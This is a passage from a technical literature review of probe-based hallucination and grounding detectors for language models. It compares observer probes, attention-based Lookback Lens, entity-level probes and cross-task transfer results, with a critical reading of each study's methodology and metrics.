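A probe can use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the text. CH-Wang and colleagues also passed Llama 2 13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions, trained probes on those states, and found no significant difference in detection. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on a separate observer model. They gave a frozen model a source followed by a continuation and trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the final full stop. Rathmayr and colleagues also rely entirely on an observer model in *Grounding Probes*.

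Language models wrote the labelled sentences. In 1,000 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum (BBC articles with one-sentence summaries), GPT-4.1 mini replaced a summary sentence with either a faithful one or one containing an invented detail. For ContraTales, a new set of 2,000 examples, another model wrote short stories whose last sentence either fits the first or contradicts it. In one story, a man who has been bald for ten years goes to the barber for either scalp oil (consistent) or a haircut (contradictory).

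With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.97 on XSum and 0.75 on ContraTales. With the 27B version, it reached 0.84 on ContraTales. If half of the endings in that dataset are contradictory, as the pairs suggest, flagging every ending as contradictory would give an F1 of 0.67, so the 9B result is modest.

O'Neill and colleagues describe all these errors as intrinsic, but the model that wrote the errors in the news sets was prompted for a made-up detail absent from the article. By the definition above, most of those errors are extrinsic, and only ContraTales consists of contradictions. The gap between 0.99 and 0.75 fits the finding that additions are easier to detect, though the two kinds of data also differ in genre and in the model that wrote them.

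The news scores may be high because sentences written to contain an invented detail sound different from sentences written to be faithful, which a probe could detect without using the article. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that prompted errors may contain such patterns, which could inflate their results. They consider ContraTales less vulnerable, but some of its endings also contain hints. A woman with a peanut allergy refuses a peanut butter sandwich in the correct ending and eats it in the wrong one. A man who can't swim watches the swimmers in the correct ending and swims laps in the wrong one. If correct endings often have people refusing or watching, a probe could use the ending alone to help identify them. Running the observer without the source would have measured this, but O'Neill and colleagues don't report that test.

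It also limits what their transfer result can show. A probe trained on one news set lost very little on the other, while a measure of word overlap fell from 0.78 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.42 on XSum. But the two sets differ mainly in who published the articles. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the labelled sentences for both, with the same instructions and 40-word limit, and the same observer processed them. A probe that had learned only how GPT-4.1 mini invents details would transfer just as well. Training on news and testing on ContraTales, or on errors that people had found in ordinary model output, would be much harder tests.

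In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained the observer further on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings and then fitted a new probe, which raised F1 for the 9B model from 0.75 to 0.89. They call this unsupervised because it needs no new labels for errors, but someone still has to know which endings are correct. They tested the new probe on held-out data but do not say whether the correct endings in that data were also used to train the observer. If they were, the probe could have been detecting sentences from the observer's training data.

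### Less invention, more repetition

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the direction affects writing. They trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, scaled its weight vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −60 and 60, and added the result to the same layer at the start of a summary. The model wrote 128 summaries at each strength. GPT-4.1 judged whether they contained unsupported content, and a text-matching program checked them for repetition.

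At strength 60, 86% of the summaries contained unsupported content and fewer than 5% were repetitive. At −60, unsupported content fell to 35%, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive. A repetitive summary makes few separate claims, so it has fewer chances to include an unsupported one. The negative setting may therefore have reduced unsupported content largely by making the model say less.

O'Neill and colleagues also ran the Gemma 2 9B probe on a million passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The lowest-scoring passages consistently contained repeated text, such as the same forum post twice, while the highest-scoring ones had no clear pattern. These results, too, are what a direction that distinguishes new material from repeated material would produce. Such a direction would also help the probe on the news sets, because an invented detail is new relative to the article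 and a faithful sentence mostly restates it. O'Neill and colleagues don't report steering with a random direction of the same length, so it is also unclear how much of the repetition in the steered text any large change to the activations would cause.

### Names, dates and citations in long answers

Long answers mix true and false details, and the question often comes without a source. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar items as a model writes them. The prompts asked for detailed answers on topics such as medicine, legal cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out these items, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated.

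These labels mark whether a claim is true in the world, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues' labels mark whether a supplied source supports it. In the Harwick summary, an accurate web search would support the café but not "2019", while the grounding labels treat "2019" as supported and the café as unsupported. Obeso and colleagues state that they do not target contradictions of a supplied source. Their results therefore help show whether probes can read hidden states token by token in long text, but they are only indirect evidence about grounding.

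The search labels are also noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. At those rates, if 20 of 100 items are wrong, Claude flags about 16 of them along with 13 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags are mistaken. Some of those mistakes could be systematic. An obscure but real person, such as the librarian Tom Hale, may not appear in any search result, so a probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure facts as well as false ones.

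Marked spans are often longer than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties when training the probe:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\, \ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Here *p* is the probe's score for token *i*, *y* is the label of a token or a span *s*, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The weight *w* makes tokens inside marked spans count ten times as much as others. The first sum penalizes each token separately. The second uses only the highest score in each span, so its penalty is small when at least one token in a false span scores high or every token in a true span scores low. During training, ω rises gradually from 0 to 1.

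The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The two uncertainty measures, perplexity and semantic entropy, need no training.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
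| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Neither HealthBench nor MATH was in the training data. The task on MATH was to detect wrong solutions, so the result there suggests that the probe measures something broader than invented names.

The adapters in the last column are small sets of extra weights that Obeso and colleagues inserted into the model's earlier layers and trained together with the probe. They improve detection, but they also change the hidden states, so they can create a signal that was not linearly readable before. The linear probe does not change the model, so its results are better evidence that the signal was already there. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains from nonlinear token-level probes, but for a similar reason, these gains may matter more for detection than for understanding how models represent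 errors.

Simple uncertainty measures give mixed results on long answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that output probability and entropy predicted the correctness of claims in LongFact answers no better than guessing. In Obeso and colleagues' tests with a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity and entropy reached 0.76 and 0.74 on the same set of prompts. The difference may come from the unit of text being scored. A claim covers many tokens, and a model's uncertainty can be about the wording rather than the fact, while a date or a name leaves less room for rephrasing.

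Obeso and colleagues also tested each model's probe on answers written by the other models. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Together with the observer results, this suggests that such probes mostly detect what any capable reader could notice about the text. They don't need an internal signal that the writer was inventing something, so their success is weak evidence that a model registers its own inventions as it writes them.

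The best probes are still not reliable enough for many uses. The version with adapters catches 72% of the false items in Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers when the cut-off is set to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones. In an answer with 40 true items and 10 false ones, it would flag about seven of the false items and four of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested stopping the model and replacing its answer with a refusal whenever the probe's score for a token was too high. On short factual questions, meaningfully reducing wrong answers this way also removed about half of the correct ones.

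### Long answers as training data for short ones

Short answers are much cheaper to label, so it would be convenient if a probe trained on them also worked on long text. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, training some only on short answers from TriviaQA and others only on long answers from LongFact. On short answers, the probes trained on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short text. On long answers, the probes trained on short text scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long text, regardless of the number of training examples.

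Training on long answers therefore helped with short answers more than training on short answers helped with long ones. The property being probed, truth in the world, was the same in both settings, but a probe trained on unanswerable questions and applied to unsupported summaries must handle a change in property as well as form.

Length may not be the only cause of the difference. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This makes the short-answer test easier and leaves the probe's training data without facts that the model gets right only some of the time. Long answers contain such facts, along with citations and legal details that trivia questions rarely ask for. Asking for the same facts in both short and long answers, without filtering the questions, would isolate the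 effect of length.

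## Moving grounding detectors between question answering, summaries and dialogue

Other researchers have run tests like Obeso and colleagues' for grounding. They trained a detector to recognise unsupported content in one task and applied it to another. The results show how much accuracy a detector can lose when the task changes. The tests don't involve the answerability signal itself, but that signal would have to keep working across the same change.

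### Attention on the source and on the response

An early detector of this kind used attention weights instead of hidden states. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model may attend less to the source, and more to its own text, when it invents something. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which distribute their attention over earlier tokens independently of one another. For each head and each new token, they computed a lookback ratio:

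$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

Here *A*(context) is the average attention weight per token of the context, and *A*(new) is the average per token of the response so far.

Suppose the context has 60 tokens and the model has written 10. If a head puts 60% of its attention on the context and 40% on the response, the average attention per token is 0.01 for the context and 0.04 for the response, so the ratio is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. When the model adds a café to the Harwick summary, the head might put only 30% on the context and 70% on the response. The averages are then 0.005 and 0.07, and the ratio falls to about 0.07.

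Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every token gets 1,024 ratios, one per head. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratios over a span of text and trained a logistic-regression classifier on the averages to predict whether the context supports the span. For training data, the chat version of Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. In small checks, people agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries and 94% on answers.

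Each question came with three documents, and the middle one always contained the answer. All the questions were answerable, so this detector learned from errors the model made despite having the information it needed.

### From questions to summaries and back

The table shows AUROC after training on one task and testing on the other. In the span columns, the classifier judges stretches of text that are entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In the window columns, it judges every run of eight tokens, and a run counts as unsupported if any part of it is. The entailment model is an existing text classifier trained on about 731,000 other examples.

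| Detector | Spans, questions to summaries | Spans, summaries to questions | Windows, questions to summaries | Windows, summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (no transfer) | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.813 | 0.830 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 0.794 | 0.818 | 0.561 | 0.594 |
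| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that lookback ratios generalise better than hidden states. For spans, the evidence is mixed: the ratios do better on summaries, but hidden states from layers 24 and 28 do better on questions. The effect of changing tasks also depends on the direction. On summaries, the layer-28 probe scores 0.836 after training on questions and 0.833 after training on other summaries, so its score does not drop, although the larger set of questions may have helped. On questions, it scores 0.847 after training on summaries, compared with 0.914 after training on questions.

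However, the spans may make the test too easy. Supported spans are whole responses, or everything before the first error or after the last one, while unsupported spans are the phrases GPT-4o marked. A classifier could use a span's length or position to help tell them apart, and this cue would carry over to any task labelled the same way.

Windows all have the same length, and no detector scores above 0.67 on them after a change of task. The ratios are clearly ahead, but 0.66 is still weak. Windows are harder partly because they can mix supported and unsupported words. Yet within a single task, the layer-28 probe scores higher on held-out windows than on spans, with 0.973 for question answering and 0.952 for summaries. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from one response ended up in both the training and the test half, these scores could partly reflect overlapping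 text. That would inflate the probe's scores on its own task and exaggerate the drop on the other one.

More attention to the context predicts supported text for some heads and unsupported text for others, so the idea that models attend less to the source when they produce unsupported text is only partly right. With only the 100 heads whose attention to the context most strongly predicts supported text, AUROC on spans was about 0.75 in both directions of transfer, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for the 100 most influential heads of either kind. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads linked to unsupported text may keep the response consistent with itself.

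The detector also guided text generation. At each step, the model sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one that the detector rated best. A detector trained only on CNN/DailyMail summaries raised the share of fully supported XSum summaries from 49.0% to 58.6% and the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 71.2% to 74.2%. Guiding generation with the layer-28 probe left the XSum share almost unchanged, at 48.9%.

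Their only test on dialogue used the same design. GPT-4o rated how faithful the second turn was to the first in 50 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 6.08 to 6.27 with lookback ratios and fell to 5.71 with layer 28. With so few conversations and only one model as the judge, a gain of 0.19 is weak evidence that the detector works on dialogue.

### Long inputs and rare errors

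Lookback Lens did much worse in a later comparison. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) trained the detector on RAGTruth, using attention weights from Llama 3 8B as it processed responses written by other models. RAGTruth covers question answering, news summaries and data-to-text, in which a model describes a local business from structured records. On question answering, the detector found 12.6% of the unsupported tokens, for an F1 of 0.205. Its F1 was 0.006 on data-to-text and zero on summaries.

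Ogasa and Arase give two reasons. The detector learned to label almost everything as supported, because unsupported tokens are rare, and it seemed to struggle with long inputs. Unsupported tokens make up about 5% of the test answers, 4% of the data-to-text responses and 3% of the summaries. The rates for answers and data-to-text are so close that rarity alone can't easily explain the fall from 0.205 to 0.006. Inputs average 400 tokens for questions, 788 for data-to-text and 723 for summaries.

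The formula suggests one way length could matter. In the earlier example, the ratio fell from 0.2 to about 0.07 when the head attended less to a context of 60 tokens. If the context had 600 tokens and attention were divided the same way, the ratio would fall from 0.024 to 0.007. This difference is only about an eighth as large, which makes it harder to use in a classifier that penalises large weights.

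The F1 of zero may also reflect a misplaced cut-off rather than a lack of information in the ratios. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.73 for the Lookback Lens classifier on RAGTruth responses from open models, with the three tasks pooled. AUROC rose to 0.838 when a recurrent network processed the same ratios in sequence. Neighbouring tokens help because errors come in runs. In RAGTruth, the word after an unsupported one is also unsupported 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported one.

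Summaries are difficult for other methods too. Ogasa and Arase's detector uses the attention between response tokens, and its best version with unmodified attention weights had an F1 of 0.563 on questions, 0.553 on data-to-text and 0.427 on summaries. A version of Llama 3 8B that they fine-tuned to mark unsupported spans also scored lowest on summaries, with 0.597, 0.504 and 0.416 on the same three tasks. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested lightweight detectors that use only the text and found none of the single-pass methods usable on summaries. Some of the errors they missed were single altered facts, which the entailment model could not check because it had cut off the relevant part of the article.

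A detector may also learn the mix of errors typical of one task. CH-Wang and colleagues found additions easier to detect than contradictions, and Ogasa and Arase's results agree for questions and summaries but not for data-to-text. Ogasa and Arase's detector had a recall on clear contradictions of 4% on questions, 16% on summaries and 65% on data-to-text, and contradictions of all kinds make up about 8%, 35% and 49% of the unsupported tokens in those test sets. If the training data has a similar mix, the detector may have learned to find whichever kinds of error were common. It would then probably miss errors in a new task where a different kind is common.

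### One observer for every task

Rathmayr and colleagues tested grounding probes more widely, using an observer model that reads the source, the question and the finished response in one pass without generating text. O'Neill and colleagues had already used an observer model on news and stories, though Rathmayr and colleagues present the set-up as new. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, also used an observer model, combining 18 of its internal features and training on 72,135 samples from five datasets.

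Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states of the response tokens at one layer (mean pooling). They rescale each number in the average to a common spread and keep only the 512 directions along which the training examples vary most. Logistic regression then gives the probability that the response contains unsupported content. Every step before that probability is linear, so the probe is one weighted sum of the averaged hidden state. They trained the probe on RAGTruth's 15,090 annotated training responses.

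Averaging matters because an error can occur anywhere in the response. If the Harwick summary mentions a café in its second sentence, a probe on the last few tokens can detect the error only if later states still encode it. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.803, depending on the observer, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-last token.

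The best layers were near the middle of the model, and using the final layer instead lowered scores by 0.05 to 0.08. Rathmayr and colleagues searched only the upper half of each model, so an earlier layer might do better. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which probes models answering financial questions, also found that averaging over the answer worked better than using the last prompt token. Its scores levelled off about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

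The probe also needs protection against overfitting. Without the reduction to 512 directions, the probe on Qwen 2.5 14B ranked its training responses almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on the test set, compared with 0.894 with the reduction. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. When a trained classifier transfers badly, it may have overfitted its training set, in which case it would do poorly even on new examples of the same task.

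AUROC on the test set was 0.879 to 0.894 across the four observers, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as a score, but this gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. Slobodkin and colleagues had found a similar gap between hidden states and replies for answerability. The gap here may be partly due to the wording of the question, since Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one wording and did not tune it.

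### Results by task and on HaluEval

To test transfer, Rathmayr and colleagues applied the same probes, without further training, to 30,000 examples from HaluEval, a collection of questions, dialogues and summaries. The ranges in the table cover the four observers.

| Task | Unsupported responses in RAGTruth's test set | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 17.8% | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
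| Data-to-text | 64.3% | 0.861–0.880 | Not included |
| Summaries | 22.7% | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | Not included | Not included | 0.682–0.804 |

The scores for single tasks are a better guide than the pooled scores of 0.879 to 0.894. Data-to-text responses are unsupported far more often than the others, so a detector can raise its pooled score just by recognising this task. A rule that gives every data-to-text response a high score and everything else a low one would reach about 0.72 on the pooled data without checking any claims. The 14B observer averages 0.859 over the three tasks, compared with 0.894 pooled.

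On RAGTruth, every observer scores lowest on summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues rule out length as the reason, because a summary's length hardly predicts whether it contains an error. The scores are probably not low because errors in summaries are too short to affect an average taken over mostly supported words, either. By Ogasa and Arase's token counts, unsupported tokens make up roughly 13% of a faulty summary and only 6% of a faulty data-to-text response, yet the probes do better on data-to-text.

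The hidden states still have their largest advantage over other methods on summaries. LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth's annotations, scores 0.746 on summaries, while the 14B probe scores 0.838. On questions, they score 0.855 and 0.858, respectively.

On HaluEval, the probes do well on questions, worse on dialogue and worst on summaries, even though RAGTruth's training data contains thousands of summaries and no dialogue. They score 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. Including a task in the training data therefore doesn't ensure that a detector will work on another dataset for that task. Rathmayr and colleagues call dialogue the weakest task and say the most plausible reason is that RAGTruth contains none, but this doesn't explain the even lower scores on summaries.

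Changing datasets can lower performance this much even within question answering. In *Confidently Wrong*, performance fell by roughly 0.07 to 0.16 when probes were moved between two sets of financial questions, FinQA and TAT-QA. On the new dataset, the transferred probes usually did worse than simple signals from the model's output. So the loss on HaluEval's summaries may have less to do with summaries than with how the two datasets differ.

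One such difference is how the errors arose. RAGTruth's errors occurred in ordinary model output, while GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's unsupported responses on request, to contrast with human-annotated correct responses. Chuang and colleagues decided against HaluEval because a classifier might learn to recognise who wrote a response. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes weren't trained on HaluEval, so they can't have learned authorship cues from it. But errors written on request may differ from those the probes learned from, as CH-Wang and colleagues' results with edited examples suggest.

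The high scores on questions may also partly reflect answer length. Three of the four observers score higher on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth's, which suggests that HaluEval's are easier. On RAGTruth's questions, response length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.712, so a probe trained there could learn to flag longer answers. The examples in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* include correct answers as short as "two" and fabrications that are whole sentences, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". If HaluEval has the same pattern, a probe that relies partly on length would do well on its questions but gain much less on summaries, where correct and incorrect responses are more alike in length. Comparing answers of equal length would show how much of the score doesn't depend on length. Rathmayr and colleagues did this for RAGTruth as a whole, and AUROC fell only from 0.894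 to 0.881, but they don't report the same check for HaluEval.

### The token before the response

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the prompt, close to where Lavi and colleagues read their answerability direction. These probes scored only 0.522 to 0.524, barely above guessing, which Rathmayr and colleagues consider unsurprising because that token comes before the response.

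RAGTruth makes the task harder still because it includes responses from six models to each context. As with the ten Harwick summaries, a probe at this position has to give all six responses the same score. The score therefore can't reflect which model wrote a response, even though 55.8% of Mistral 7B's responses contain unsupported content, a far higher share than GPT-4's. Ji et al. and Moreno Cencerrado et al. had an easier problem because they predicted the failures of a single model at a time, so the RAGTruth result doesn't contradict theirs.

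Even so, these reasons don't fully explain a score as low as 0.52. The prompt shows which task it belongs to, and in the full training set about 69% of data-to-text responses contain unsupported content, compared with 31% for the other two tasks. A probe that recognised only the task would therefore score about 0.68. A probe should easily distinguish structured records from a news article using hidden states, so something else probably lowered the score. The 5,000 responses used for this comparison may have been less varied than the full set, or the probe may have overfitted. Separate results for each task would help to settle this. They would also show whether the state before the response predicts errors within question answering, where some prompts lack the information needed to answer the question.

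### Training on correct answers instead of grounding

Because annotated summaries are scarce and short questions with known answers are plentiful, Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on question-answering data without any context. They labelled each answer by its word overlap with a reference answer and then tested the probes on RAGTruth.

| Observer | Trained on correct answers | Trained on grounding, all dimensions | Trained on grounding, 512 directions |
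|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.642 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.888 |

The probes trained on correct answers did worse in every case, even though they had 428,619 examples for the Qwen models and 100,000 for Llama, compared with 15,090 annotated responses. Rathmayr and colleagues recommend matching the training labels to the intended use, and the results support this as practical advice.

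However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the probes trained on answer correctness used all dimensions of the hidden state, read a different layer and ran on observers compressed to 4-bit precision. The gap shrinks from 0.162–0.236 to 0.080–0.208 when the grounding probes also use all dimensions. The training data also differed in whether it included a context and in the form of the text, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from replacing correctness labels with grounding labels.

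It is also doubtful whether the probes trained on correct answers detect grounding at all. Their scores of 0.642 to 0.723 are no better than the 0.72 that a rule could reach by recognising data-to-text responses, and response length alone reaches 0.664 on the same test set. Results within each task would show whether anything about correctness carried over. A score pooled across tasks would leave the same doubt about an answerability probe tested on RAGTruth.

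### Transfer between PsiloQA and RAGTruth

For each word, Itkin's main detector computes 33 features, including overlap with the source, entailment scores and the word's improbability under a small separate model, and combines them with a recurrent network. It uses no internal states, so it shows how a grounding detector transfers without them.

Itkin trained a recurrent grounding detector on RAGTruth and on PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset with marked unsupported spans, and tested each version on the other dataset. The version trained on PsiloQA had an AUROC of 0.744 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained on RAGTruth. The version trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.634 on PsiloQA. Logistic regression on the same features also transferred better from PsiloQA to RAGTruth (0.692) than in the other direction (0.618), so the asymmetry doesn't depend on the recurrent network.

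Training on PsiloQA gives better transfer than training on RAGTruth, even though PsiloQA supplied only 4,250 examples, all of them questions, and RAGTruth supplied 12,826 across three tasks. Itkin attributes this to PsiloQA having more errors to learn from. About 53% of its tokens are unsupported, against 5.6% in RAGTruth, so it has roughly three times as many unsupported tokens overall.

This is plausible, but the two scores come from different test sets, and PsiloQA may be harder for these features. Each transferred detector should be compared with one trained on the dataset it is tested on, as is possible here for RAGTruth. A more direct way to test Itkin's explanation would be to remove unsupported examples from PsiloQA's training set until it had as few as RAGTruth's, and see whether the advantage disappears. The large difference in density could also reflect different rules for marking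 spans, so the detector would have to adapt to a new definition of an error as well as to new text.

The result still suggests that training on questions can help with other tasks, since two-thirds of RAGTruth's test responses are summaries or data-to-text. But the 0.744 is calculated across all three tasks together, so it doesn't show how well the detector works on summaries.

### No direct test of an answerability direction

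All these detectors were trained on responses labeled for grounding or correctness. A more direct test would apply an answerability direction fitted on extractive questions, such as Lavi and colleagues' direction from SQuAD 2.0, unchanged to requests for summaries or to dialogue. A search of research preprints found no study that does this. Lavi and colleagues' tests on opinions and false premises go beyond extractive questions but still use questions.

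RAGTruth would be a practical place to try it. Four of its six models have open weights, so a researcher could fit the direction on each model's hidden states and read it just before that model's responses. RAGTruth's question prompts tell the model to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" when information is missing, much like Lavi and colleagues' prompt, while its summary prompts ask only for a summary within a given length. Scoring each model and task separately would show whether the direction predicts unsupported content in answers, in summaries or in both.

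Two responses that Ogasa and Arase discuss suggest what such a test might find. In one, the question asks how elements, compounds and mixtures differ, and the response explains how elements and compounds bond, although the passages contain nothing about this. An answerability direction might detect this gap from the prompt. In the other, a news article reports that American national parks will be free for one weekend during a week of events, but the summary says two weekends. The article contained the correct information, so even a direction that detected missing information perfectly would not have flagged the prompt.

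## A controlled comparison of probes as the task changes

The transfer tests above used different detectors, labels and amounts of training data, so it is hard to tell why one probe transferred better than another. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Joe Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a testing framework that varies the source of the training data but keeps the amount of training data and the test data fixed. They used it to train more than 2,000 probes.

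These probes predict correctness, meaning how well a finished response agrees with a reference answer, rather than answerability or grounding. The results therefore can't show whether the answerability signal carries over to summaries, but they do show how much worse a probe of this general kind performs when the task changes, and how much the drop depends on the probe's design and labels.

### Five sources of training data

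Answers average about two words in three of the six test sets: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage). The average is 37.5 words across the other three, which are PubmedQA (biomedical questions) and the news summary sets XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Stacey and colleagues call these three sets long-form, although PubmedQA is question answering and 37 words is only a sentence or two.

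They trained a separate probe for each test set under five conditions, always with 1,800 examples:

| Training data | When testing on questions | When testing on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | The test set's own training data | The test set's own training data |
| Nine other datasets | Six question sets, three summary sets | Seven question sets, two summary sets |
| One dataset, same task | Medical questions (MedQUAD) | Summaries of chats (SamSum) |
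| Several datasets, different task | Three summary sets | Six question sets |
| One dataset, different task | Summaries of chats | Medical questions |

The main probe is a small neural network that takes as input the average hidden state of the response tokens at a middle layer (layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The label is AlignScore, a score from 0 to 1 that an entailment-style model gives by comparing the response with the reference answer. Researchers call any such scoring rule a correctness function. As with Ji and colleagues' labels, a fully grounded summary can still score badly.

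### The prediction-rejection ratio

AUROC requires responses to be either right or wrong, but AlignScore gives partial credit. Stacey and colleagues therefore use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much the average quality of the remaining responses rises as someone discards the ones the probe trusts least:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

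Each *A* is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of responses discarded. Suppose four responses, A to D, have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The best strategy discards D first and then C. The probe makes one mistake and discards C before D. For so few responses, the average of each row can stand in for the area:

| Order of discarding | None discarded | One | Two | Three | Average |
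|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (D, C, A) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Probe (C, D, A) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Random, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

PRR is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60) = 0.75. A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0 on average, and discarding good responses first gives a score below 0.

Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so misplaced cut-offs like those in Lavi and colleagues' transfers can't explain a drop in PRR.

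### Short answers and longer outputs

The table gives PRR for the middle-layer probe, averaged over three test sets in each row. The last column gives the probability that the model assigned to its own response, a baseline that needs no training.

| Model and outputs | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
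| Llama 3.1 8B, short | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, short | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B, long | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the score of Llama's probe falls from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.46 when the training data comes from elsewhere. The probe still ranks answers better than chance, but token probability does better in all of these conditions. Of the eleven trained methods in the main comparison, only one beat token probability on short answers after a change of training data, by 0.02 on one model, and that method itself uses token probability. Token probability would therefore usually work better on new short-answer questions than a probe trained on other data.

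On the longer outputs, the probe starts at 0.32 and falls to between 0.03 and 0.12, while token probability is no better than chance. A likely reason is that token probability also reflects uncertainty about wording, as it does with claims in long answers. Eight other training-free methods, including semantic entropy, do little better, averaging at most 0.10 on Llama.

Stacey and colleagues combined the probe with token probability, giving token probability more weight the further a response was from the training data. On short answers, this kept Llama's PRR between 0.57 and 0.61 in the transfer conditions, mostly because the combined method relied on token probability. On the longer outputs, where token probability was not useful, the method scored between −0.01 and 0.03.

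The results don't follow Stacey and colleagues' ordering of the conditions from small shift to large. On short answers, Llama's probe does worse after training on medical questions (0.26) than after training on summaries (0.35). Most of this gap comes from CoQA, where the scores are 0.03 and 0.33. On TriviaQA, training on medical questions works better. Sharing a task is evidently not enough to make two datasets similar for a probe. Some of these gaps may also be noise, since most results come from a single training run. Across five runs of the transfer from summaries to SciQ, PRR had a standard deviation of 0.10.

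The long-form average also doesn't show the change most relevant here, from questions to summaries. The separate results for Llama are below. All the probes were trained on AlignScore labels, but the test labels came from either AlignScore or GPT-5, which judged each response against the reference.

| Trained on | XSum, AlignScore | XSum, GPT-5 | CNN/DailyMail, AlignScore | CNN/DailyMail, GPT-5 |
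|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Summaries of chats | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six question sets | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Medical questions | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

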